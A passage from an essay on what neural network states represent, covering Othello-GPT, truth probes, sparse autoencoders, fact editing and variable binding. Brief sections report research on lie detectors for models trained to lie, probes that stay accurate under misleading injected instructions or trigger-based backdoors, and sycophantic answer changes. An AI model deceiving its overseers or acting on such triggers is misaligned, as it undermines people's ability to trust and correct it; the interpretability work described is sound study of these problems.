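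The results do bear on Duede's argument about retraining, because they show that relations among neurons can be stable even when individual weights are not. The networks started from different random weights, yet those trained with dropout ended up with similar enough relations among their output neurons for the matching to work every time.

It is less clear that the measure shows what the neurons represent. One objection is that the matching procedure is an external decoder. Lässig replies that the procedure, unlike the convention for reading an image file, discovers structure already in the network, and that it works across networks with different hidden layers. This reply is fair for relational position, but the labels "3" and "7" come from the five reference networks, and the procedure is limited to ten interpretations. Zero ambiguity among those ten does not rule out any of the interpretations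 outside the list.

Lässig acknowledges that the experiments measure ambiguity given a context, such as the type of network and the dataset. A decoder could tell from the output weights whether a dropout network had learned digits or items of clothing 99.8 percent of the time, and Lässig suggests that a universal decoder might one day work out the whole context from a network's structure. But suppose a factory makes ten kinds of bent metal parts, and photographs of them are pixel-for-pixel identical to the images of digits. Training on these photographs from the same starting weights would produce the same network, so no decoder that reads only the network could tell whether its neurons stand for numerals or metal parts.

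## What experiments show about which content a state has

Some rival accounts of a state's content predict exactly the same activations and behaviour, as with Lässig's numerals and bent metal parts, so no experiment on the network could distinguish them. Others, such as "red cup" and "red vessel", predict different responses to a red bowl. What we can learn from an experiment therefore depends on which accounts predict different results for it.

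### A network that predicts Othello moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of moves. (This is a different Li from the one who led the beaker experiments.) The network's only input was a sequence of tokens, each standing for one of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. Nobody gave it the rules or the layout of the board. One version learned from championship games and another from 20 million games of random legal moves.

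After training on random games, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the full range of games was only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, while nonlinear probes, which were small networks themselves, were wrong as little as 1.7 percent of the time. On an untrained network, the nonlinear probes were wrong about 25 percent of the time, so their accuracy on the trained network didn't come simply from computing the board from the moves.

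To test whether the network used this information, the researchers adjusted its activations until the probe read one square as the opposite colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves and missing legal moves as errors. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on altered boards that no legal game could produce.

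The result for impossible boards rules out the possibility that the activations represent only which past games could have led to the present position, since no game leads to an impossible board. But the network could still represent a fact about the moves for each square, such as "black made the last move that affected E6". In legal play this is true exactly when E6 holds a black disc, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two contents.

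### "Mine" and "black"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes were up to 99.6 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent when discs were labelled by colour.

"E6 is mine" and "E6 is black" are different contents because they are correct in different circumstances. Suppose a black disc stays on E6 for several moves. "E6 is black" is correct the whole time, while "E6 is mine" is correct when black is about to move and incorrect when white is. But anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out one from the other. Let *m* be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is the opponent's, and let *t* be 1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's:

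| | Black to move (*t* = 1) | White to move (*t* = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mine (*m* = 1) | black disc | white disc |
| Opponent's (*m* = −1) | white disc | black disc |

The disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1. No linear probe can read the colour from *m* and *t*, because it would need weights *a* and *b* and a threshold *c* such that *am* + *bt* is above *c* for black discs and not for white ones. The two black cases require *a* + *b* > *c* and −*a* − *b* > *c*, which add up to 0 > 2*c*. The two white cases require *a* − *b* ≤ *c* and −*a* + *b* ≤ *c*, which add up to 0 ≤ 2*c*. The two results can't both be true. A nonlinear probe can in effect multiply *m* and *t*, which would explain why Li and colleagues needed one to read colour.

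A successful linear probe is some evidence for "mine", since later parts of the network can use a linear code without first multiplying anything. An intervention by Nanda and colleagues is better evidence. They changed a square by adding a vector for "mine", which is the same on both players' turns, and this reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. The vector makes E6 black on black's turn and white on white's, which a vector for "black" couldn't do.

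The rules of the game also make "mine" a natural choice. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out that whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's. But a network that tracked the discs' colours and whose turn it was would predict legal moves equally well, so the training objective alone doesn't explain why the network uses "mine".

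Nanda and colleagues warn that which content counts as natural can depend on the observer. They imagine a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects. We could say that it represents the distance nonlinearly or the squared distance linearly. This case is harder than that of "mine" and "black", because "the distance is 3" and "the squared distance is 9" are correct in exactly the same circumstances.

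### The board or the legal moves

The probes can decode every square of the board from Othello-GPT's states, including squares that make no difference to the next move. This is one reason to doubt that the states represent only which moves are legal and nothing about the discs, even though training rewarded only legal moves.

The added vectors give a stronger reason to think that the vector for E6 represents the disc there rather than the legality of a move. Changing the disc on E6 can make one move legal on one board, a different move legal on another, and none on a third. When the vector was added, the predictions changed in ways that depended on the other discs, as expected if later layers combine information about E6 with information about other squares. If the vector directly represented that a certain move was legal, adding it would promote that move whatever the rest of the board looked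 like.

Nanda and colleagues found, though, that from about the thirtieth move the network often computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the complete board, so those predictions can't have come from a finished representation of the board. Changing how the network represented a square still had the right effect in these later positions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The network therefore seems to have several ways to find legal moves, and only some of them use the whole board.

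Later attempts to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT suggest that it computes the board state with many local rules. One neuron roughly follows the rule "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal, and some respond mainly to how far the game has progressed. The evidence that each neuron implements a single rule is mixed, and *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, reports mild evidence against it.

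These findings are compatible with the claim that the network represents individual squares, because a state can have a simple content even if the network computes it in a messy way. The rule above also provides an example of error, since it wrongly marks B4 as the opponent's when B4 already belongs to the player about to move. Later layers usually correct this. But the findings count against attributing a general content such as "this line of discs is trapped", which would apply anywhere on the board.

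The basic result holds for more than one type of network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them recovered the layout of the board and learned very similar features. This similarity does not show whether the models represent discs or facts about lists of moves, since either could be true of all seven.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Researchers use truth probes to test whether any internal state of a language model marks a statement as true. A truth probe is a classifier trained on the model's activations for statements that people have labelled true or false. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported that such probes were fairly accurate even on subjects they hadn't been trained on.

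In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) built similar probes for Meta's LLaMA 30b and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes that were 81 to 83 percent accurate on ordinary scientific statements were only 37 to 41 percent accurate on negated ones. When they added the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to between 53 and 60 percent.

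A probe that ignored the word "not" would classify a statement and its negation the same way. It would get about 18 percent of the negated statements right, because it would be wrong about the negation of every statement it had classified correctly. The actual probes scored between 18 percent and chance, so they seem to have tracked something other than truth or simply the truth of the sentence without "not".

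More recent work shows that the answer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. In layers 4 to 10 of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the score on negated statements was close to 0, which means the probes almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly. The early probes are therefore better described as detecting that a city and a country belong together, and the middle-layer probes as detecting that a statement is true.

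A model can also carry both contents at once. *Represented but misread* (2026) studied two models trained only to predict text. A probe could read the truth of every negated statement from their activations, but one model's answers reflected this information only weakly and the other's tended to be reversed. A second probe, trained on simple statements, also got the negated ones backwards. The models' answers may have followed this cruder content, but the researchers didn't check this statement by statement. Fine-tuning corrected the answers.

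The probes could also be responding to wording rather than truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this by training classifiers on the words alone, and they did little better than chance on most truth datasets. On negated statements about Spanish–English translation, a classifier trained on statements about cities scored 0.50, while Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama-2 models. Number comparisons were an exception. Classifiers trained on "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, probably because a large first number tends to make a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. In the same test, the probe on the smaller Llama-2 model scored only 0.07, and the probe on the larger one scored 0.55. The probes may therefore still be responding to wording in these comparisons.

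### Truth and common assertion

It is harder to rule out that the state's content is "people commonly assert this" rather than "this is true". To train a probe, researchers need statements whose labels nobody disputes, and such statements are nearly always either both true and generally accepted or neither. Levinstein and Herrmann list other contents that would fit equally well, including "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". Some labels even fit common assertion better than truth. Azaria and Mitchell's data labels the claim that humans have five senses as true, although many scientists would dispute it.

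One way to avoid labels is to require only that a probe's outputs be consistent. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a method that uses pairs of statements, each consisting of a statement *x*⁺ and its negation *x*⁻. If *p* is the probability the probe gives to a statement, training minimises:

(1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻))² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on simple statements and their negations, the probes met both requirements but were only 50 to 57 percent accurate. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned which statements contained a negation.

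More data wouldn't solve the underlying problem, because "true and commonly believed" passes this kind of consistency test just as "true" does. For any property P of a statement, the probability that the statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P add up to 1.

Role-play can help test whether a probe tracks truth or what a model would say in character. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the person would have believed, such as that the "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If a truth probe tracked what the character would say, its scores for the first kind should rise to the level of true statements. In a Llama model they fine-tuned to play these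 characters, the scores rose by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 for typical false statements to 1 for typical true ones. When challenged, the model defended the character's false beliefs only 14 percent of the time. The direction that separated the two kinds of false statement was almost perpendicular to the truth direction.

This is good evidence against the content being "the character would assert this", but weaker evidence against it being "informed people assert this today", because present-day text matches the researchers' labels. Sturgeon and colleagues also accept that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) similarly argues that truth probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely accepted belief.

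Testing a model on common misconceptions doesn't by itself show whether a state represents truth or what people commonly assert. Suppose a probe reads "bats are blind" as true. The state might correctly represent what people commonly assert, or it might represent truth and be mistaken because the model learned from text that contained the misconception. The probe's reading fits both descriptions, as in the case of the frog and the bee. To decide between them, it would help to know whether the model had enough evidence to reject the misconception, and whether its other states and answers relied on the correct information about bats.

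*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) applied truth probes to models' own answers. The probes' readings sometimes differed from the facts, but they predicted when a model would retract an answer. This suggests that the probes detect what the model treats as true, which we would expect if the state they read represents truth and is sometimes wrong.

### Four conditions for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. Each can hold to a greater or lesser degree:

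- *Accuracy*: what the state represents as true should mostly be true, on matters where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: its verdicts should be consistent across negations, other logical combinations and different wordings.
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state should work for different subjects.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

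The conditions overlap with Harding's criteria of information, use and misrepresentation, but coherence and uniformity are new, and they rule out rival interpretations of a state's content that accuracy can't. For example, "this city and this country belong together" is accurate for simple statements, but it fails coherence when the statements contain "not" and uniformity when they are about arithmetic.

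Judging coherence also requires deciding how finely to divide contents. Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a model should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as the same belief, since both describe the same state of affairs. If a state responded differently to the two sentences, they would count this against calling it a belief. Someone who favours structured propositions could take the same result as evidence of two contents.

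Recent experiments give mixed results on uniformity. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on counting statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on similar statements about five. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was present but in a different direction. Asking the model whether a statement was correct also changed the direction the probes found. The models tested had at most nine billion parameters, so larger ones may be more uniform.

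In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with five kinds of truth, including definitions, facts about fiction and ethical judgments. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. They did no better when the prompt asked for statements from a dishonest person and the researchers labelled the true statements as lies. A probe for truth should have got these labels backwards, and a probe for what the user expected should have got them right, so a score near chance supports neither interpretation.

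Training on every kind of case at once produced a direction that worked for all of them. But pushing activations along that general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing them along directions specific to one kind of truth made the answers better.

A single direction may also be the wrong way to represent belief. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that probes with one axis, running from false to true, have no category for statements that a model's knowledge doesn't settle. A state that marks a claim as false has a different content from one that leaves the claim open, as in situation theory, but such a probe can give both the same low score.

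*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models that had been trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and checked those beliefs against the models' written reasoning. Detectors that used activations had worked fairly well when a prompt told a model to lie, but they did much worse on these 13 models. The paper concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

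### Sparse autoencoder features

Probes can find only the contents that researchers think to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that instead learns its own list, or dictionary, of directions in activation space. It rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few of these directions. The directions are called features, and each feature **d**ᵢ has a strength *f*ᵢ that is zero for most inputs. In a simple version, with every direction of length 1, training minimises:

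‖**x** − Σ*f*ᵢ**d**ᵢ‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises large total strength, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose the dictionary contains the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. The total strengths are 7 and 5, so the second term favours using the third feature alone. If we removed that feature, the same vector would count as a mixture of the other two. The contents we read from a vector can therefore depend on the dictionary as well as on the network.

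In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, using dictionaries of up to about 34 million features. They tested how specific some features were by having another model rate, from 0 to 3, how well text matched each feature's proposed meaning. Text that activated a feature strongly nearly always got the top rating, while text that activated it weakly often matched the meaning less closely.

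One feature responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, and was active for both photographs of it and mentions of it in several languages, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. This is good evidence that the feature does not represent the English words "Golden Gate Bridge". But it was also weakly active for other bridges and tourist attractions. If it represents only the Golden Gate Bridge, those responses are mistakes or noise. If it represents how closely something resembles or relates to that bridge, they may be correct. To decide between these interpretations, we would need to know whether later layers use the weak activity or only the strong.

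The researchers also fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This shows that the feature affects the output, but both interpretations predict that a very strong activation will make the model write about the bridge.

Larger dictionaries also divide contents more finely. One feature for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary corresponded to two in the next and eleven in the largest. The network was the same in each case, so the number of features doesn't show how finely the network itself divides the subject.

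In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found that they could break many features down into others. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into features for scientists, Germany and fame. The same year, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data from different random starting points, and in one comparison of large autoencoders only about 30 percent of the features matched. So as of 2026, sparse autoencoders can suggest contents nobody had thought to test, but they don't provide a definitive list of what a network represents. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest that such methods might still reveal a more complicated kind of uniformity than a single truth direction.

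### Editing a fact

Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, an experiment that tests a different pair of contents. To find where to make the edit, they first added noise to the activations for a subject's name, so that the model could no longer complete a fact about the subject. They then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the answer. The results pointed to processing in the middle layers at the last token of the name. They changed the weights there so that the tower's name would produce a vector leading to "Rome".

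The edited model also produces advice to fly to Rome, so the edit did more than make it write "Rome" after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in".

There are two possible explanations for why the model still fails to name the tower when asked about Rome. The model may store separate links from the tower to its city and from the city to its tower, both about the tower's location. The edit would then have changed only one of two vehicles. Alternatively, the links may be one-way associations between words, with no content about the tower. "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and "Rome contains the Eiffel Tower" are true in the same possible worlds, so the failure alone does not show whether the difference lies in the content or only in the vehicles.

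A 2023 study by Lukas Berglund and colleagues gives some support to separate storage. They fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that the models usually couldn't answer questions that required "B is A". When the same kind of fact appeared in the prompt, models could answer in both directions. The limit therefore seems to come from how weights store and retrieve facts, and it need not apply to what activations represent while a model reads a text.

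A successful edit doesn't show where the original fact was stored. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layers Meng's method identified were a poor guide to which layers were best to edit. An edit can override a fact in one place even if the model normally retrieves it from another.

The table sets out which rivals each experiment separates and which it leaves standing. None of them could rule out permuted reference.

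| Experiment | Rivals separated | Rivals left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Othello-GPT: altered boards that no game could reach | The present board / the set of games that could have led to it | Discs on squares / facts about which moves affected each square |
| Othello-GPT: adding a vector for "mine" | "Mine" / "black"; the state of one square / a particular move being legal | Discs on squares / facts about which moves affected each square |
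| Truth probes on negated statements | "True" / "these things belong together", in middle layers | "True" / "informed people assert this" |
| Classifiers that use only wording | "True" / "worded in a certain way", on most datasets | The same pair, for comparisons of numbers |
| Playing historical characters | "True" / "this character would assert it" | "True" / "coherent or likely" |
| Golden Gate Bridge feature | The bridge / its English name | That bridge alone / degree of resemblance or relation to it |
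| Eiffel Tower edit | A link that affects travel advice / a fixed response to one phrase | One of two stored links about the tower / a one-way association between words |

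## Whether vectors can tell apart situations made of the same parts

Most of these experiments tested one property of one thing, such as the disc on E6. To represent that a red cup is left of a blue cup, a network must also keep track of which cup is on which side. Keeping track of which property or role belongs to which object is called binding.

### Adding and multiplying vectors

Suppose a network represents red with (1, 0) and blue with (0, 1), and represents a scene by adding the vectors for the things in it. A scene with red to the left of blue and a scene with blue to the left of red then get the same vector, (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). Adding a vector for "left of" doesn't help, because both sums would include it.

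The two-unit cups layer avoids the problem by giving each arrangement its own unit. But ten colours form 90 ordered pairs, so a layer like this would need 90 units for a single relation. Nothing it learned about red being left of blue would carry over to red being left of green.

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed multiplying before adding. Each role gets a vector too, for example (1, 1) for left and (1, −1) for right. To bind a colour to a role, we multiply every number in the colour vector by every number in the role vector, which gives a small matrix called their tensor product. Red on the left has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), and blue on the right has the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). Adding the matrices for the two cups gives a different result for each scene:

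| | Red left, blue right | Blue left, red right |
|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 1 | 1, −1 |
| Second row | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A layer of four units could carry either matrix. To find which colour is on the left, we multiply each row by the vector for left, entry by entry, add up the results, and divide by 2 (the vector's squared length). For the original scene, the first row gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1 and the second gives (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the answer is (1, 0), which is red. The same steps give (0, 1), which is blue, for the swapped scene.

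This method is exact because the two role vectors are perpendicular. If left were (1, 0) and right were (0.6, 0.8), reading the original scene with the vector for left would give (1, 0.6), which is red mixed with some blue. Reading it with (1, −0.75) instead removes the blue. Such a vector exists for every role as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. If a network has more roles than its role vectors have dimensions, some interference is unavoidable.

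With ten colours and these two roles, a tensor product needs only 20 numbers. It needs more when one role is nested in another, as in "the left cup in the right-hand photograph". Each further level of nesting doubles the count here, or multiplies it by 100 if the role vectors have 100 dimensions.

### Fodor and McLaughlin's reply

Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered Smolensky the same year. They count one symbol as a classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. For example, the word "red" is on the page whenever "red is left of blue" is, so a machine that reads the sentence can respond to the word. The matrix for the original scene doesn't meet this requirement, because it consists of four activations, none of which is the vector for red or for left. Those four activations determine everything the network does next. Fodor and McLaughlin conclude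 that the parts of a tensor product aren't present, so they can't cause anything and can't explain why a system that can represent one scene can also represent the other.

The matrix alone doesn't even determine what its parts are. We get the same four numbers by binding (1, 1), a blend of red and blue, to the role (1, 0) and binding (1, −1), red minus blue, to the role (0, 1).

The philosopher Tim van Gelder replied that a representation can have parts in a weaker sense, as long as reliable processes can build the whole from the parts and recover the parts from the whole. The parts don't have to be present in between. In another 1990 paper, Chalmers showed that a network can use such structure without recovering the parts first. One network learned to compress short active sentences, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive versions into vectors of a fixed size. A second network learned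 to turn the vector for an active sentence directly into the vector for its passive version, and it also succeeded on sentences outside its training set.

Chalmers's result shows that an operation can respond to structure even when the representations lack classical constituents. It doesn't show that systematicity is guaranteed, since the second network could have been trained to transform only some of the sentences. Fodor and McLaughlin wanted that guarantee, so the result leaves the 1988 dilemma unanswered on this point.

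Their point about causes seems weaker. Suppose we replace red with green in the original scene by subtracting the matrix for red on the left and adding the one for green on the left. Every later unit that reads the colour on the left will respond as if to green, while units that read the colour on the right won't change. Separate locations are useful mainly because they let a system use and change each part without disturbing the others, and here the system can do that without them. This weakens the reply a defender could make, that a real cause needs a location of its own. The later units also give us a reason to prefer one way of dividing up the matrix, because they read it with the vectors for left and right and not with the alternatives.

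Experiments are needed to find out whether a trained network's parts work like this. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) turned several of Fodor's requirements into tests for networks that classify images. Each of 18 made-up categories combined a layout, a shape and a style of outline. The networks passed tests of whether they encoded the same part in the same way across categories, and of whether researchers could remove one part and leave the others intact. They failed the causal tests, which required that removing a part damage the classification of all and only the categories that contain it. Lovering and Pavlick think that with better tools for analysing internal states, networks might pass these tests too. Their categories don't raise the binding problem, because a combination such as "ring, oval, fuzzy" has no order, so a plain sum of vectors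 can represent it.

### Binding vectors in language models

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied how language models keep track of which items in a text are paired. In a typical text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to name Bob's city. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds one tag to the vectors for "Alice" and "France", and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". To answer a question about Bob, it would then select the country with Bob's tag.

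They estimated the difference between two tags, since they couldn't observe a tag directly. They averaged the activations for the first country over many texts, did the same for the second country, and subtracted the first average from the second. The particular countries average out, leaving the difference between the tags. Adding this difference to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second's should swap the tags. The table shows how often LLaMA-30b, a model from 2023, then gave the answer that matched the original text.

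| Change to the activations | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Swap the people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Swap both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same size to both | 97% | 100% |

After the swap, the model almost always gave the other person's city. If the swap had merely damaged the model, it would have guessed, and about half of its answers would have been right. Swapping both sets of tags restored the original pairs, as the proposal predicts.

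The tags also affected reasoning. In a harder test, a larger model read where two people lived and then which colour the person in each city liked (the person in Paris liked tan, for example). It had to name each person's favourite colour. Swapping one set of tags cut its accuracy from 73–79 percent to 24–28 percent, and swapping both sets brought it back up to 71–77 percent.

These tags work only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each word, which a tensor product does not need. If we added the four vectors, the sum would contain Alice, Bob, France, Thailand and two copies of each tag, no matter who lived where. This separation bears on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, which is about parts that share one vector. In a transformer, "Alice" and "France" have their own vectors at different places in the text, much like words on a page. Only a name and its tag share a vector.

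The tags are also less like symbols, such as a program's variable names, because they can become gradually harder to tell apart. Feng and Steinhardt found that weighted sums of tags usually worked as tags too, provided the two in use were far enough apart. When they were close together, the model's accuracy fell to about 50 percent.

Feng and Steinhardt tested how general the tags were by taking the tag differences from one task and using them in the task about capitals, this time with three pairs, so that guessing would be right a third of the time. Differences from the capitals task itself gave 88 percent accuracy, compared with 80 percent for those from a task about favourite foods, 71 percent for those from one about coloured shapes, and 31 percent for random vectors. The model therefore seems to use much the same tags for different subjects, though not exactly the same.

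The mechanism isn't universal. In a multiple-choice task, a different model had to link the letters A and C with the options "Positive" and "Negative". Feng and Steinhardt took a text with the letters swapped and copied over its vectors for the last part of each option ("ative") and the space after it. This was almost enough to reverse the model's answers. Those tokens were identical in both texts, so their vectors must already have contained the letter. Feng and Steinhardt call this direct binding, and it is closer to having a dedicated unit for each combination than to using a reusable tag.

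### Reading out propositions

If tags show which words belong together, researchers can use them to recover whole statements. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. Given a text about where people live, one probe finds the names and another finds the countries. The method then compares their vectors within the part of activation space that carries the tags. If the text says Greg lives in Italy, the vectors for "Greg" and "Italy" are similar there, and the method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The researchers found this part of the space by measuring how the model's answers changed when they altered the vectors for a name and an attribute together.

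The researchers trained the probes on simple templates, but the probes also worked when the same facts appeared as short stories or in Spanish. They scored the probes with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of statements on both the recovered list and the correct list by the number on at least one of them. The probes came within 10 percent of the score from asking the model directly.

The probes also remained accurate in three settings where the model's answers did not follow the text: when the text contained instructions meant to mislead the model, when the model had been trained to misbehave in response to a trigger, and when its answers reflected gender stereotypes about occupations. This counts against reading the states as "the model will say that Greg lives in Italy", because the states still matched the text when the answers did not.

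Chalmers calls the method suggestive but highly regimented, since researchers must decide in advance which kinds of statement to look for. The evidence for sentence-like structure also has a gap. In Chalmers's description, separate probes detect the name, the country and the link between them, but none detects which relation the link represents. The researchers supply "LivesIn", presumably because people and countries are always related that way in these texts. A method like this could turn "Greg has never been to Italy" into LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model binds Greg to Italy than that it has a reusable part meaning "lives in".

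### Following variables through a program

In a computer program, the lines "q = b" and "b = q" have the same parts, but the first gives q the value of b and the second does the reverse. For *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a small transformer on 450,000 programs of 17 lines each. A program might contain "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", mixed with irrelevant lines, followed by a query for the value of z. Up to four steps separated the queried variable from its number.

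At first the network learned only to answer with a number, and was right about 12 percent of the time. It then learned to answer with a number from the first or second line, which was often correct, and its accuracy rose to 56 percent. Eventually it got more than 99.9 percent of new programs right.

To find out how, the researchers ran the trained network on the same program with the 8 changed to another number. They copied activations from that run into the original run, one location at a time, and checked whether the answer changed to the new number. The locations where it did showed that the number moved along the chain from "8" to the "b" in the second line, then to the "q" in the third, and finally to the question. The same component in the eighth layer helped with both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses one procedure instead of learning each step separately.

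Wu and colleagues also found that the vector at the end of a line stores the variable's name and its value in different directions, with 10 directions for numbers and 26 for names. Swapping only the number directions between two programs had the expected effect 92.17 percent of the time, and swapping only the name directions did so 87.08 percent of the time. The vector therefore works somewhat like a labelled location in a computer's memory, whose label and contents can change independently.

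But the network kept its early shortcut. When the answer was in the first line, its first layers sent that number straight to the end of the program, and it used the general method mostly where the shortcut would fail. On chains of four steps, the interventions could trace the number only through the second step, so they don't show how the network completes the longest chains, though it almost always gets them right.

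This is the closest of these experiments to the two cup scenes, because it includes a relation between two things of the same kind. But the variable on the right of a line must already have a value, so the network might partly tell the two roles apart by which variable appeared earlier. It would have no such cue for "red is left of blue".

### Longer texts and changing situations

Later research suggests that the tags partly represent order. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a common finding that models record the order of the things in a text, whatever those things are. If box A holds an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, a model asked about box B looks up "second" and then finds the second fruit. This is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the vectors to different positions in the text made little difference,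 because a vector can carry the information "second" with it when researchers move it.

Counting works less well in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) tested nine models on ten tasks and found that this method worked for things near the beginning or end of a text but was unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with two other methods, which *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) summarises. The lexical method uses the identity of the thing in the question, here box B, and the reflexive method uses the identity of the answer itself. These methods carry different information. If a text listed box D second and put the banana in it, a state that marks the banana as "second" would be correct, but a state that marks it as "in box B" would not.

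Bindings also have to change when the situation does. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) traced these updates in Gemma and Llama models to a small set of attention heads. When a head compares words, one word supplies a "query" vector and the others supply "key" vectors. The updated binding shows up clearly in both kinds of vector in Gemma, but mainly in the keys in Llama. Two models can therefore update bindings using somewhat different vehicles.

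No single vector seems to hold the whole situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts in which objects move between seven boxes. Probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the vector for the last word. Wu and colleagues similarly found that their network tracked only what it needed to answer the question, rather than the state of the whole program. So if a language model represents the complete arrangement, it probably does so with a collection of vectors across the text.

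A word that takes part in two relations is a harder case. If Alice prepares some food and Bob eats it, adding both people's tags to the vector for "food" shows that both are connected to it, but not who cooked. *Slot Machines* (2026) reports that open-source models struggle to put two bindings on one word, while frontier models manage it. It suggests several explanations, including separate slots within the vector or storing one of the bindings on a neighbouring word. It also notes that in Feng and Steinhardt's work the tag depended partly on the verb, so the tags on "food" differed somewhat between "prepares" and "consumes". Such a tag would carry information about the role as well as the pair.

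*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) proposes a more orderly code for such cases, with one index for the thing and another for the relation. If a cup was made in Australia and designed in Italy, the two countries would share the index for the cup but have different indices for the relation. This code resembles a tensor product, and it would supply the part that researchers have to add themselves when they use propositional probes.

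### Klein's argument that transformers use lists

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, argues that transformers process language in a format no richer than a list, while people need a richer one, such as a tree. Klein identifies a format by what a system can do to its items and what stays the same as a result. A list is a linear format because, unlike a set, it puts its items in order. Trees and graphs are supralinear because they have further structure, such as the grouping of "the old man" into a phrase within a sentence.

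The argument begins with what a transformer's basic operations ignore. Let X be the vectors for the words of a text, T(X) the transformer's output, and P a way of shuffling the vectors. If every word can draw on every other, and nothing in the vectors indicates position, then:

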